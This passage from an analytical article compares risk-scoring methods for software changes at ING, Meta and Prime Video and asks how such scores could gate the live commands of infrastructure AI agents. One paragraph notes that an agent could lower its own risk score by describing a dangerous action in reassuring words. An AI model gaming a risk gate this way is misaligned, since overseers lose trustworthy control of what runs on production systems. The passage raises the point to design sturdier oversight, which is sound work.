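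The table's other figures allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful changes each method caught, assuming that 2.4% of changes in the test months were harmful and that the formula is as published. By this estimate, LightGBM flagged about 7% of all changes and caught about 6% of the harmful ones, no better than picking at random. XGBoost flagged about 10% and caught about 20%. The bank's rules flagged about 45% and caught about 75%. These estimates come from rounded numbers, so they could be off by a fair amount, but they don't support the conclusion that LightGBM is the safest choice.

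The last column, AUC, is better evidence for learning from records. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The rules are barely above that, while XGBoost reaches 0.71. That would be useful for deciding which changes to look at first, but it's too weak to be the only basis for deciding what may run.

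Learned models also depend on good records. A change is labeled as the cause of an incident only if an engineer recorded the link. Only half of the changes had the product field filled in, so Kapel and colleagues could add the team records only for those. The most influential inputs were the written descriptions of the change, followed by the name of the system and the team responsible. The availability rating was among the top 15 inputs, but most of the other facts in the bank's rules were not. The other ratings can still be useful, because the model predicts whether an incident will happen, while a criticality rating mainly describes how much harm it would do.

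### From reviewed code to live commands

The most useful idea for infrastructure agents is probably Meta's separation of the score from the cutoff. The score estimates how risky a change is, and the cutoff depends on the calendar. The shop could let its agent take most routine actions on an ordinary Tuesday and only the safest fifth during the sale. Unlike an all-or-nothing freeze rule in code, this would leave room for low-risk repairs. Because the cutoff sits outside the model, it would work even if the agent doesn't respond to being told that the stakes are high.

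The operator should set the cutoff using past actions and then keep it fixed for a while, as Meta did in its freezes. A gate that instead admits the safest fifth of the agent's proposals each day will still admit a fifth on a day when all of them are dangerous.

RADAR's safety records for individual tasks would also work well for infrastructure agents. A company could keep separate records for "restart the receipt service" and "restart the inventory database", and give each task its own limits. The number of past runs matters as much as a clean result. After 20 restarts without an incident, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, while after 1,500 it is unlikely to be above 0.2%.

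The scores themselves don't transfer to live commands. Meta's language model uses a title, a test plan and several lines of code, and Prime Video's classifier measures the structure of the code. A command to restart a database contains almost nothing to measure, so its score would have to rely on operational context, which is hard to collect. Meta has started to score configuration changes, which are closer to an agent's work, but in 2025 it said those models were at an earlier stage.

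Code changes also have protections that a restart lacks. At Meta, a change goes through automated tests and reaches a small part of the system first, and engineers can roll it back if early results are bad. RADAR's waiting period gives a person time to object. A restart takes effect within seconds and can't be tried on 1% of a single database. Meta calculates scores in close to real time, which is fast enough for a restart, but no later safeguard would catch a wrong score.

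An agent also writes much of the text that such a score would be based on. ING's learned model relies heavily on written descriptions, and Meta's interface advises developers to expand test plans that are too short. An agent could lower its score by describing a dangerous action in reassuring words, even without intending to mislead. A score for live commands therefore needs to use the same trusted sources as a policy engine.

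Finally, few companies have enough data. If two in a thousand of an agent's actions caused harm, the company would need about 75,000 actions to collect as many harmful examples as Prime Video had, and someone would have to trace each incident to the action that caused it. Until then, a company is better off with a few fixed rules and a log of every action, its context and what happened next.
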